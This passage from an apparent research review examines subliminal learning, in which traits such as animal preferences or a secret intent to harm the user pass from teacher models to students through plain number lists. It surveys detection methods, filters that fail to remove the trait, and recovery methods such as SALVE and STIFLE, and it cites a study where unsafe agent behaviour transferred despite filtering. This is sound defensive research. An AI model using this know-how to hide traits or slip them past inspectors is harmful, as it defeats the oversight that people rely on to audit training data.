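Cloud and colleagues tried and failed to have language models find the trait in the numbers, but those models had to come up with the trait themselves. Amram set an easier task, in which a model saw two candidate system prompts and one list of numbers and had to choose which of two assistants, A or B, had written the list. The score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters. Amram averaged it over both orders of the prompts to cancel any bias toward one letter, then added up the scores of thirty lists.

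Amram gave this task to Olmo 3, which had written the lists, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These are the AUCs for batches of thirty:

| Prompts behind the lists | Olmo 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls or no trait prompt | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Secretly wants to harm the user or to befriend them | 0.33 | 0.45 |

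Chance has a large effect at this batch size. When Amram shuffled the labels showing which model wrote each list, nine in ten of the AUCs fell within a range about 0.3 wide, centred near 0.5. Amram ran this check on the base-model scores, not on the prompted classifiers. If the classifiers' scores are about as noisy, 0.61 for owls against trains is within the range expected from chance, and 0.68 is only just outside it.

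The 0.02 can't be luck, because it means that if we pick one batch of owl lists and one of ordinary lists, Olmo's score picks the ordinary batch as the owl-lover's work 98% of the time. Something in the lists affects the answer quite reliably, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give a nearly perfect detector, but an inspector without labelled examples can't know that it needs reversing, which is why Amram reports the figure as it is.

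Nobody has established why the classifiers get this comparison backwards. A chat model may associate a love of owls with some deliberate pattern in the numbers. But in Kim and Choi's measurements, any topic in the prompt makes Qwen continue rising or falling sequences 2 to 3 percentage points less often. If Olmo's lists change in the same way, the ordinary lists would look more patterned than the owl lists, and a classifier that associates owls with patterns would mistake the ordinary lists for the owl lists.

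The results for owls and eagles are better, and about as good as those of Amram's likelihood method, which reached 0.84 with a standard error of 0.05. Surprisingly, the two birds of prey are easier to tell apart than an owl and a train. A classifier might have a fixed association, say between eagles and high numbers, that happens to be right for one pair of traits and irrelevant or wrong for another. Adding up thirty lists magnifies the association whether it is right or wrong, so a good result on one pair is little evidence that the classifier will do well on another.

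Small details of the procedure can also change the outcome. Owls against eagles was the main example in an earlier version of Amram's paper. After Amram corrected the classifiers to score each list with the prompts in both orders, they did about as well as the likelihood method on that pair, and owls against trains became the main example.

Olmo's failure is the more surprising of the two because its own probabilities separate owl lists from ordinary lists almost perfectly when it has the real prompts. Predicting the digits under each prompt repeats the calculation that produced them. Answering a question about who wrote them is a different calculation that requires a learned connection between these digits and owls. The model may not have that connection, even though its weights produced the difference between the lists.

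### How many numbers would it take?

An inspector could ignore single lists and count digits across a whole dataset. Take the earlier invented example, in which the neutral model writes an 8 as the second digit 10% of the time and the slug-loving teacher 11%. Suppose the inspector wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and finds a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The quantity of numbers needed from each model is

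n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89] / (0.11 − 0.10)² ≈ 14,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. At ten numbers per answer, the inspector needs about 1,470 answers from the teacher and as many from the control. An inspector who already knew the control's rate exactly would need only about 7,200 numbers from the teacher. The earlier figure of 5,500 was lower still because it was calculated with both rates known and was based only on the average evidence to expect.

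The inspector doesn't know in advance, however, that the digit to watch is an 8 in second place, and so has to test ten digits in each of three positions, or 30 candidates. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the inspector should expect one or two false alarms even if the two sources are identical. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 30, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.14 and the required sample to about 30,000 numbers from each model.

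The requirement grows quickly as the shift gets smaller or the event gets rarer:

| What the inspector counts | Change to detect | Numbers per model, one candidate | Numbers per model, corrected for all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit in one position (30 candidates) | 10% to 11% | 14,700 | 30,000 |
| One digit in one position (30 candidates) | 10% to 10.5% | 57,800 | 117,000 |
| One whole number (1,000 candidates) | 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.6 million | 5.0 million |

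A training set of 10,000 answers holds at most about 100,000 numbers. That is enough to detect a one-percentage-point change in how often a digit appears, but far too few to detect a 10% rise in the frequency of one particular number. The panda plot covered 30,000 answers, or at most 300,000 numbers, so it couldn't have shown such a rise either.

The formula also treats every number as an independent draw. In practice, each number depends on the request and on the rest of the list, as the runs of 183 and 111 show, so the true requirement can be higher. Giving both models the same requests removes some of this extra variation. Kim and Choi account for the remaining variation by keeping the answers to each request together when they estimate their error.

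### What a matched control makes possible

With enough data and a good control, differences do appear. Kim and Choi tested teacher models prompted with 16 traits (eight animals and eight emotions) in six formats, which ranged from lists of numbers to strings of punctuation and short lines of code. In Qwen3-4B, they found at least one over-represented character in 84 of the 96 combinations of trait and format. In lists of numbers alone, they found an over-represented digit for every trait except calmness. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found over-represented characters in 47 of the 96 combinations, but no over-represented digit in lists of numbers for any of the eight emotions.

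These counts don't contradict the poor results on single lists, because Kim and Choi compared far more text. For lists of numbers, each teacher and its control wrote two batches of about 98,000 new numbers. Kim and Choi looked for over-represented characters in the first batch, then checked the best candidates in the second. In Qwen's numbers, a character counted only if its excess in the second batch was at least half a percentage point and at least three standard errors. With batches of that size, a half-point change from 10% is between three and four standard errors.

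Without the half-point minimum, even two neutral prompts differ in the 8 to 40 frequencies mentioned earlier. Kim and Choi set the minimum for each model and format by comparing ten neutral prompts, taking the largest difference in each comparison, and doubling the median of those differences. They then ran 24 further comparisons between neutral prompts, and no character passed.

The traits' effects are not much larger than this noise. About 70% of the prompted teachers' combinations had a difference above the threshold, 21% had one above twice the threshold, and none had one above four times the threshold. So in Qwen's numbers, none of the 16 traits changed the frequency of any digit in any position by more than two percentage points. More than half of the neutral comparisons also had a difference above half the threshold.

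More data can't solve this problem, because a larger sample reduces the random error but also makes the harmless difference between two neutral prompts statistically significant. An inspector needs a control that differs from the teacher in the trait and in as little else as possible. Experimenters can make one because they know the model, the requests, the prompt and the sampling settings, but someone who downloads a dataset may know none of these.

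Inspection can be much less sensitive with an approximate control than with an exact one. For fine-tuned teachers, whose controls are separately trained models, the detection threshold for Qwen's numbers rises from 0.50 to 4.16 percentage points. That is more than twice the largest change any of the 16 prompted traits could have produced. An inspector who could compare the numbers only with those from a similar but separately trained model would probably miss all 16 traits with this method.

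The hardware a model runs on can also affect which numbers it produces. Ansari ran the same models with the same prompts on two machines that store values in different 16-bit formats. At temperature 1, the two machines' distributions for a "random" number typically differed by about 2% of the total probability. Generating a single random number is a different task from continuing a list, so the figure may not carry over, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the trait effects that inspectors hope to find.

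### From a difference to a trait

Even when an inspector has a matched control and finds a reliable difference, the trait may not be the cause. In Kim and Choi's data, for example, Qwen writes fewer numbers that start with 1 when its prompt has a topic. This is because the neutral model more often continues a rising sequence past 999 (9.6% against 6.5% to 7.7%), and the numbers just above 999 start with 1. An inspector couldn't identify a favourite animal from this difference, because a prompt about any animal produces it.

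Most of the easily visible differences are common to all the traits. Kim and Choi identified the first few over-represented characters for each trait in Qwen's lists of numbers, hexadecimal digits and DNA letters, and between 73% and 96% of them were over-represented for every trait. An inspector who finds these characters can tell that the prompt probably contained something, but it might be a harmless instruction.

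The differences between traits are even harder to interpret. The owl and turtle teachers' balances of high and low numbers were both 2.4 points lower than the neutral model's. The raven and dolphin teachers' were both 0.3 points lower, which is almost the same as having no preference. The direction of the shift gives a hint about the animal's size and speed, but even an exact measurement leaves several animals equally plausible.

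Kim and Choi could identify an animal from its full pattern because they already had a sample from each candidate teacher to compare it with. An inspector would have to produce such samples for every trait worth considering, using the same model and ideally the same prompt wording. The inspector could not identify a trait this way if nobody had thought to sample it, and samples from one model would be largely useless for another.

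Using common knowledge to guess which numbers signal a preference doesn't work either. Students still acquired the preference when Blank and colleagues used a cat filter that also looked for a 4, for a cat's paws. Such rules also flag innocent lists. A rule that treats any digit 9 as a sign of cats would flag about 96% of lists of ten truly random three-digit numbers.

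## Why does removing suspicious numbers not remove the preference?

The simplest filter for removing a preference from a set of numbers deletes answers that contain the trait's name, but the usual recipe has already discarded any answer that isn't a list of numbers. In the lists that Kim and Choi used to train student models, no answer contained the preferred animal's name or any three-letter piece of it, so a name filter would remove nothing.

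A filter that looks for meaning may do little better, even when the data contains plenty of meaning. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a test on logs of AI agents' actions that had already passed a keyword filter. A language model checked 1,200 logs for destructive behaviour and removed one. Average transfer over three training runs was 41.8% with this extra check and 35.5% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

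Blocking words can fail even when the student's training involves words. Madl trained students on a teacher's full probabilities but excluded the 55 single-token entries on a public blocklist of offensive terms from the calculation. The teachers favoured five of the blocked tokens, and all five still became at least a thousand times more likely in the students. Most of these tokens' neighbours in the output embedding weren't on the list, so the students could learn the preference from those neighbours.

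### Banning one digit at a time

The next remedy is to remove the digits that differ. Kim and Choi tested it on teachers with a trait prompt by repeating these steps:

1. Compare the teacher's answers with the control's, as described earlier, to find the character that the teacher overuses most at some position in a number.
2. Forbid that character at that position for both models.
3. Generate everything again, and stop when no character exceeds the noise threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

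The ban applies while the model writes. Before each pick, it sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero.

For example, the slug-loving teacher at first wrote too many 8s as the second digit. When that was banned, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it overused 8 as the third digit. After the third ban, no other digit stood out. For the teachers that loved snails, chubs and warblers, there was always another character to ban, up to the limit of 16.

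Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had an overused character, and in 102 of those, another character became overused after the first ban. Kim and Choi call this the *balloon effect*, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. In lists of numbers from Qwen3-4B, it occurred with 12 of the 16 traits. It never occurred in 24 runs that compared two neutral prompts, but none of those runs had an overused character to ban.

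The first few replacements were mostly the characters that any trait prompt makes more common, but later ones depended more on the trait. Kim and Choi applied the same bans to all eight animal teachers. For numbers, 17 of the 32 combinations of teacher and ban set produced a character that the teacher clearly used more often than the other animal teachers did. Without bans, two of the eight teachers produced such a character. So the bans seem to have made some differences between animals more visible.

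### Why another digit takes its place

Banning a digit doesn't change the model's internal state at a given point in the text, so the trait prompt still raises some tokens' scores and lowers others. The ban only rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens to add up to 1, which leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged.

An invented example with three digits shows how this exposes a new difference:

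| Digit | Control | Teacher | Control, 8 banned | Teacher, 8 banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 24% | 50% | 44.4% |

Before the ban, only 8 looks suspicious, because both models write 7 equally often. Once 8 is banned, the teacher writes 7 more often than the control by 5.6 percentage points. The teacher already favoured 7 over 3, but its extra 8s hid this. A ban removes the difference completely only if the trait affects all the remaining options equally.

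In real lists of numbers, rescaling the original frequencies accounts for only 56% of the size of the new excesses. The text also changes, because once a model writes a permitted digit in place of a banned one, every later digit depends on that choice.

Kim and Choi also checked whether the trait's effect on the internal state persists. They ran the model on answers from each round with the trait prompt, a neutral prompt and another trait's prompt, and isolated the part of the final state specific to the trait. In Qwen, the lowest cosine between this part and its original direction over a series of bans was typically 0.977, compared with 0.989 for two samples without a ban, so the direction had hardly changed. In all 789 comparisons, this part was closer to the same trait's original direction than to the original direction of any of the seven other traits.

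Even with this direction, a defender can't reliably predict which digit to ban next. The permitted character that the trait promoted most became the next overused one in only 18% to 31% of rounds. The trait usually promotes several characters by similar amounts, and which one becomes overused also depends on how common each one already was and on the text so far.

In the most extreme version, Kim and Choi banned every digit while still asking for numbers. The snail teacher then wrote "Snail" in 1.9% of list items. When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote words such as "snip" and "snoo". This is a stress test rather than a realistic defence, because the ban makes the task impossible and any practical filter would discard these answers.

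The method can't start with fine-tuned teachers because they didn't overuse any digit by more than the noise threshold. When all digits were banned, they too wrote the animal's name, and when the first fragment of the name was also banned, they showed no further sign of the preference. But ordinary lists of numbers don't contain that fragment, so filtering it out would leave them unchanged.

### What students learn from the altered numbers

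Students may not learn the preference from an overused digit, so Kim and Choi also trained students on altered numbers. They used only the raven-loving and snail-loving Qwen3-4B teachers and measured transfer as before. With unaltered numbers, the odds of "raven" against "snail" were on average about 1.7% higher in the raven lover's student than in the snail lover's. This effect is so small that any percentage reduction in it is hard to measure precisely.

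The first alteration removed the difference in average size between the two teachers' numbers. Kim and Choi chose which unedited answers to include, and how often, so that the average first digit was the same for both teachers. This also nearly eliminated the difference in their balance of high and low numbers. The other alterations prevented both teachers from using either four or fourteen combinations of character and position as they wrote. The table shows how much remained compared with unaltered numbers. Its last column is the average log-likelihood ratio per token between the two teachers, which measures how well their probabilities distinguish one teacher's lists from the other's.

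| Change to the numbers | Datasets per teacher | Transfer left | Log-likelihood ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first digit equalised | 15 | 104% | 98% |
| Same selection method, unrelated quantity | 15 | 83% | 99% |
| Four combinations banned | 35 | 64% | 86% |
| Fourteen combinations banned | 35 | 26% | 53% |

The size of the numbers was the easiest difference to interpret, but it mattered little for transfer. Equalising the average size left transfer at 104%, although the result for an unrelated quantity shows that chance alone could hide a moderate change. The two teachers also still differed in other ways. About 83% of the difference in how often each first digit appeared remained, because two sets of numbers can have the same average but different digit frequencies.

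The wider ban, by contrast, removed about three quarters of the transfer, even though the difference between the teachers' character frequencies was still 81% of its original size. The size of that difference is therefore a poor predictor of what a student learns.

The log-likelihood ratio tracks transfer better across the conditions, perhaps because it accounts for each digit's context. But among datasets altered in the same way, a higher ratio wasn't detectably associated with more transfer, so it may not predict what a student will learn from a particular dataset.

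Bans can reduce transfer, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction is 3% to 70% for the narrower ban and 42% to 106% for the wider one. A reduction above 100% would mean the effect had reversed. Kim and Choi tested only these two sets of bans, and some transfer remained after both.

Fourteen bans are also a severe restriction. Banning five digits in each of two positions and four in the third, for example, would leave only 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 of the 1,000 possible three-digit combinations. A teacher can write new lists within these limits, but someone who has only a finished dataset would have to discard answers. If all digits are equally common and each answer has eight new numbers, banning one digit in one position would remove 57% of the answers. Four such bans would remove about 97%, and fourteen would remove almost all of them.

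Kim and Choi fixed every new number in advance, so that the teachers could vary only the commas, the spacing and the length of the list. The two teachers then gave identical answers more than nine times in ten. Their students still differed, but in the wrong direction, with the raven-loving teacher's students leaning towards snails. This reversal appeared in all five comparisons, drawn from three datasets, but a second pair of animals showed little or no effect. The reversal suggests that students can also learn from differences outside the digits, although it isn't transfer of the preference.

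### Removing tokens or answers by their probability

A defender who has the original model can use probability instead of appearance to choose what to remove. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded from the student's training the first token in each answer where the teacher's choice differed from the original model's. This removed under 6% of the tokens and reduced their measure of transfer by 45% with 10,000 answers (from 2.00 to 1.10), but by only 16% with 60,000 (from 8.50 to 7.10).

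More data can outweigh this kind of filtering. Students trained on 20,000 answers with the tokens left out scored 4.80, more than twice the score of students trained on 10,000 complete answers. This filtering also removes only the first difference, so any later ones remain. Transfer fell much further when Kim and Choi left out every token where their two teachers diverged, but they could find these tokens only because they had both teachers.

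Another option is to discard whole lists. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) took lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher and ranked them by how much more probable they were under an owl prompt than under prompts about four other animals. They divided the lists into six equal groups and trained a student on each group. Students trained on the top two groups named owls in about 16% of their answers, and the other four students did so in less than 1%.

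Most of the lists taught no preference for owls, which is promising for a filter. But the teacher preferred cats, and students trained on its most owl-like lists favoured owls, so removing lists to suppress one preference might strengthen another. Filtering also looks harder for a harmful trait. When Liu and colleagues similarly ranked the lists of a teacher with a malicious prompt, five of the six groups produced students that gave harmful answers 13% to 41% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences between groups were weaker in Llama.

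### Changing the model instead of the numbers

If the preference persists inside the teacher, a defender could try to block it there. Kim and Choi tried this by patching the relay heads, which pass the stored preference on as each new number begins. The raven and snail teachers were writing ordinary lists at the time, with no numbers banned.

Transfer fell by 46% compared with patching twenty random heads (95% interval 20% to 72%). Patching the identity heads as well brought the reduction to 52% (18% to 87%). Patching only the identity heads gave a 33% reduction, with an interval that just included zero. Patching the random heads had no detectable effect. The intervals are too wide to show whether adding the identity heads helps, or whether patching reduces transfer more or less than the fourteen-character ban does.

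Patching has the advantage of leaving the format unchanged. The patched teachers could still use any digit in any position, and their lists were about as long and varied as before. Choosing the relay heads also didn't require knowing the animal, because Kim and Choi had selected them with prompts about "huge" and "tiny".

Patching has a practical weakness as a defence for prompted teachers. It requires running the same model without the trait prompt, and anyone who can do that could have that model write the numbers instead. Patching would be more useful for a fine-tuned teacher, whose preference can't be removed by deleting a sentence from the prompt. However, Kim and Choi didn't train students on numbers from patched fine-tuned teachers, and those teachers store the trait differently, so the result may not apply to them.

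A defender can also restrict the student instead of changing the teacher or the numbers. Liu and colleagues penalized the student during training whenever it moved too far along a direction associated with the trait. In Qwen, this reduced owl answers from about 31% to 2%, close to the untrained model's 1%, and harmful answers from about 30% to 6%. But they had to know the trait to find the direction. Egan and colleagues see this requirement as the main limitation of existing defences, because someone who suspects a teacher has a hidden trait usually doesn't know what the trait is.

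## Which methods can read the preference, and what must they know?

Several methods can recover a preference from lists of numbers, but each also requires a shortlist of possible traits, the weights of the model that wrote the lists, or several different datasets from that model.

### With a shortlist of traits

Amram's method is for an investigator who has some traits in mind and a model related to the one that wrote the numbers. The investigator describes an assistant with each trait in a short paragraph, for example one that loves owls and one that loves trains. A base model then reads a transcript that begins with one of these paragraphs and continues with the request for numbers, and the investigator calculates how probable the list is as the assistant's reply. The score for a list is its log-likelihood ratio under the two descriptions:

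score = log P(list | owl description, request) − log P(list | train description, request)

Every token contributes to the score. If the base model gives the next digit a probability of 31% after the owl description and 30% after the train description, that digit adds log(31/30), or about 0.033, in favour of owls. The method needs no training and no labelled examples.

The same calculation gives the best possible score when it uses the model that wrote the lists and the prompts that model had. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. If we know exactly how probable the data are under each hypothesis, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true cases than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The teacher drew its digits from its own probabilities under its prompt, so only that model with that prompt gives the exact values,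 and a base model with a paragraph about owls gives an approximation.

The approximation performs much worse than the exact calculation. On single lists, the exact calculation reached an AUC of 0.97 for owls against no prompt, 0.88 for owls against trains and 0.82 for owls against eagles, while the base model reached 0.54, 0.62 and 0.57. The easiest comparison for the exact calculation was therefore the hardest for the base model. One likely reason is that much of the difference between a prompted and an unprompted teacher comes from having any topic in the prompt, an effect Kim and Choi found to be common to all traits. A paragraph about an owl lover may not produce this effect in a base model. When both teachers have similar prompts, this effect mostly cancels out, and the base model has to capture only the difference between owls and trains.

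### Adding up many lists

A score that is nearly useless for one list can be decisive for many. Suppose that owl lists score higher than train lists by δ on average, and that the scores of each kind have a standard deviation of σ. The totals for k independent lists then differ by kδ on average, but their standard deviation is only √k × σ, because high and low scores partly cancel. Measured in standard deviations, the gap therefore grows with √k, which explains the √k in the earlier formula for pooled lists. For owls against trains, that formula gives

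AUC for 30 lists = Φ(√30 × Φ⁻¹(0.62)) ≈ Φ(5.48 × 0.305) ≈ 0.95

Amram measured 0.96. The formula fits the other comparisons just as well, and we can also use it to estimate how many lists would give an AUC of 0.99:

| Comparison | AUC, 1 list | 10 lists: predicted, measured | 30 lists: predicted, measured | Lists for an AUC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | 0.62 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.96 | about 60 |
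| Owls or eagles | 0.57 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.84 | about 170 |
| Owls or no prompt | 0.54 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.70 | about 540 |

The figures in the last column are rough. With rounding alone, the 540 could be anything from about 420 to 700. Even 700 lists would be a small part of a training set of 10,000.

Pooling works only if the lists come from the same teacher. Amram also got better results when the base model scored each list separately than when it scored them one after another with the other lists in its context.

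### What a total score is worth

An AUC measures how well the scores rank batches whose origin the experimenter already knows. In practice, an investigator has one batch and one total, and must decide whether that total indicates a preference for owls.

If the base model's probabilities were exact, a total of Λ would mean that the odds in favour of owls were e^Λ to 1, provided both answers were equally likely beforehand. Amram checked this by fitting a corrected version:

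P(owls | Λ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aΛ + b))

Exact scores would give a = 1 and b = 0. For thirty lists in the comparison between owls and no prompt, the fit gave a = 0.12 and b = −1.87, so a total of about 16, rather than zero, corresponds to even odds. Without this correction, a total of 16 would imply odds of millions to one that the teacher loves owls. The scores for owls against trains were much closer to correct (a = 0.77 and b = 1.18).

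An investigator who can run the suspect model can correct for this. They prompt it with each candidate trait, score the lists it writes, and fit a and b to the scores. In Amram's tests, this removed most of the false confidence. But these tests were a best case, because the same model wrote the lists and supplied the correction. Corrections from another model or another pair of traits were unreliable.

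### How good must the guess be?

The description of the trait doesn't have to match the teacher's prompt word for word. Amram tried four wordings of the owl and train descriptions, and the AUC for thirty answers was at least 0.87 with each. The shortest wording stated only the assistant's favourite.

The description can work without naming the right animal. In one run on Olmo's numbers, the AUC for owls against trains was 0.91 with the owl description, 0.85 with a description of a bird lover, and 0.72 to 0.73 with descriptions of an animal lover or a dog lover. An investigator could therefore start with broad categories and narrow them down. But in Qwen's numbers, the broad descriptions worked about as well as the specific one, so an investigator could learn that the preference was for an animal but might not be able to identify owls.

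The teacher's prompt matters more than the description. Amram added a sentence to the prompts telling the teachers not to mention their favourite thing, and changed the descriptions to match. The teachers were writing only numbers, so they couldn't have mentioned an owl anyway, but the AUC for owls against trains dropped from 0.96 to 0.60, while the AUC for owls against no prompt rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Nobody has explained these changes, but they suggest that the results for the standard owl prompt may not hold for other prompts, including ones that express the same preference.

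A prompt about a secret intention is one case where the method fails on numbers. Amram told one model that it secretly wanted to harm the user and another that it secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. Both prompts also said that the model had no opportunity to act on this intention, so it should be helpful, harmless and honest. The base model told the two apart with an AUC of 0.88 from thirty ordinary text answers, but only 0.52, about chance, from thirty lists of numbers. The intentions may have left almost no trace in the digits, since the prompts didn't ask the model to let anything show. The digits may also contain a trace that the base model couldn't detect. Scoring the lists with the original model and its real prompts would show which explanation is right.

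### With a model from another family

Someone who finds a suspicious dataset may not have any version of the model that wrote it. Amram tested whether Qwen models could read Olmo's output and whether Olmo models could read Qwen's, but only on text answers. For thirty of Olmo's answers, Qwen's base model distinguished the secretly harmful model from the unprompted one with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61, even with the exact prompts.

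Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because they learn the same task from similar text, while companies train their chat models in different ways. For example, a hidden intention to harm might make the answers faintly resemble the way certain characters in fiction talk, and any base model would have learned about those characters.

This probably applies much less to numbers, since Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's version of a trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. No one has yet shown that a model from one family can identify a preference in another family's numbers.

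Amram reasonably concludes from the base model's success with numbers from its own family that some of the signal comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But this success is also limited evidence about the numbers' meaning, because the shared part of the code could be learned or accidental. The chat model began as a copy of the base model and still shares most of its structure, so the two would also share many accidental links between owls and digits.

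### With the model but no shortlist

SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for the system prompt that makes the numbers most probable. It requires the weights of the model that generated the numbers, but not a list of candidate traits or a control dataset.

The search has a well-defined target. Let s* be the teacher's real prompt and s any other prompt. With unlimited data, the average loss under s splits into two parts:

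loss(s) = H(s*) + D(s* ‖ s)

H(s*) is the uncertainty in the teacher's random choices, and it doesn't depend on s. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the real prompt. It is never negative, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the real one. To show that no other prompt can match its loss, Hu and colleagues build on a proof that, with idealised weights of unlimited precision, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same internal state in a language model.

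The proof assumes that the teacher samples from its full probabilities at temperature 1 and that nobody filters the answers. The actual datasets didn't meet these conditions, because Qwen's default settings excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition, and the researchers discarded badly formatted answers. The proof also doesn't establish how much higher the loss is for other prompts than for the real one, so a prompt about something else could in principle have almost the same loss.

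The losses mentioned earlier, 0.410 with the real prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, indicate the margin. Hu and colleagues don't state whether these are averages per token or per answer, but only per-token averages are plausible. A loss of 0.410 for a whole answer would mean the model typically gave its answer a probability of about e^−0.410, or 66%, which is far too high for a list of arbitrary numbers.

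The difference of 0.106 per token is large. An answer with ten three-digit numbers has at least 40 tokens in Qwen, so the average evidence from one answer is about 4.2 on the natural-log scale, or odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of the real prompt over the default. If such scores followed a normal distribution, the AUC for a single list would be about 0.98, close to the 0.97 that Amram measured for Olmo's owl lists with the exact prompts. However, some of this evidence shows only that the prompt had a topic, not which animal it was about.

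### How SALVE finds the prompt

Trying out every possible sentence would take forever, and a sentence can't be improved by small steps the way a set of numbers can. Hu and colleagues get around this by first looking for a prompt that isn't made of words:

1. They put 128 adjustable vectors where the model would normally see the tokens of its system prompt. They then train these vectors to make the dataset as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights. The result is a *soft prompt*, which the model can process but a person can't read.
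2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Since the soft prompt is in that position, the model tries to put it into words.
3. The reply is often generic or garbled, so they build it one sentence at a time. In each round they sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial prompts. They test all 64 results as ordinary system prompts on 256 answers from the dataset and keep the four with the lowest loss.
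4. After twelve rounds, they choose the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

A run takes about an hour and a half on one data-centre graphics processor. Hu and colleagues ran the method five times on each of four datasets, which Qwen2.5-7B had generated when prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Eighteen of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "passionately in love with and knowledgeable about all things related to owls". When the researchers gave the recovered prompts to the original model, it named the teacher's animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% when given the real prompts.

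They also tried other ways to search for a prompt. The table shows the average loss for several of them, and how much of the gap between the default prompt and the real one each search closed:

| Prompt | Average loss | Share of the gap closed | Prompts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompt | 0.410 | 100% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 75% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 67% | 17 of 20 |
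| GBDA | 0.452 | 60% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 52% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 43% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | 0% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | worse than default | 0 of 20 |

LARGO is an earlier method that also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to put it into words. GBDA, PGD and GCG use gradients to search directly for a good string of tokens. In OPRO, another language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, proposes prompts based on some of the lists, then uses the prompts' scores to propose new ones.

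A prompt can evidently explain much of the data without revealing the preference. The best GBDA prompts closed more than half of the gap, but they were gibberish. The one for the cat data included "Animals likes" and "loving" among many unrelated fragments, but never mentioned a cat. The extra step of putting the soft prompt into words seems to restrict the search to meaningful prompts, and among those the right animal usually fits best.

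LARGO usually identifies the preference, but not always. Its best prompt for the owl data described an assistant inspired by the beauty and elegance of cats. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have no obvious reason to doubt that result. Repeating the search would help, and so would checking the result by comparing likelihoods for the suspected animals.

### Where SALVE works and where it struggles

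SALVE's search can find a preference in the numbers even when students trained on them don't learn it. A test that trains a student and asks for its favourite animal can therefore miss the preference.

Hu and colleagues also diluted the Qwen datasets with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased model. As the share of biased lists grew, the prompts that SALVE recovered began to name the animal at about the same point as the students began to prefer it.

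The search was much less reliable for teachers whose preference came from a steering vector. Only 22 of 108 runs produced a prompt that named the animal. In another 36 runs, the search tried at least one such prompt but selected another with lower loss. A steered teacher has no real prompt for the search to find, and a sentence about an animal may poorly approximate a vector that acts directly on the model's state. A fine-tuned teacher has no trait prompt either, so an investigator shouldn't expect the 18-in-20 success rate for a preference that came from training.

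Some evidence suggests that the method doesn't invent traits. Hu and colleagues applied it to pairs of ordinary text answers that people use to teach models which answer is better. When they had selected the pairs to make a student flattering or malicious, the recovered prompts often described that trait, even when they used a model from a different family than the one that had selected the pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were nearly always generic. But the data were text, as in Amram's tests across families, and text leaves far more room for shared meaning than numbers do.

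### With several datasets from one teacher

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in students' weights rather than in the data. Their method, STIFLE, requires several different kinds of data from the same teacher. The investigator trains a separate student on each dataset, always starting from the same original model, and records how its weights change. Some of the change depends on the student's task, but if the teacher passes on its trait every time, the part that carries the trait should be much the same in every student.

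Averaging the changes isn't enough, because useful skills can also appear in many of the students, and they usually take up more of the change than the trait does. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the students agree:

estimate ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in weights)

The matrix S records how much the changes vary between students in each direction, and how changes in different directions vary together. Multiplying the average by the inverse of S in effect divides each part of the average by that part's variance.

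An invented example with four students and only two directions shows the effect:

| | Change along the trait | Change along a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.9 | 2 |
| Student B | 0.9 | 6 |
| Student C | 1.1 | 2 |
| Student D | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but the estimate points almost exactly along the trait.

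Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate finds the trait under three assumptions:

- Every student acquires the trait to a similar degree, while the amount of each skill varies much more.
- Students that acquire more of a skill don't systematically acquire more of the trait.
- Whatever is peculiar to one dataset cancels out in the average.

The inconsistency of a direction is its variance divided by the square of its average. If skills are at least as prominent as the trait, the squared share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most about (inconsistency of the trait / inconsistency of the most consistent skill)². In the example, the inconsistencies are 0.01 and 0.25, so the limit is 0.0016. The actual value is 0.0001.

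This method relies mostly on its assumptions. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. In their experiments, it combined nine students whose LoRA additions had about 20 million weights each. With so few students and so many weights, there is practically always a direction along which all nine changed by exactly the same amount, even if their teacher was neutral. Agreement between the students therefore isn't evidence of a trait, and the investigator still has to find out what the direction does.

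### What STIFLE recovered

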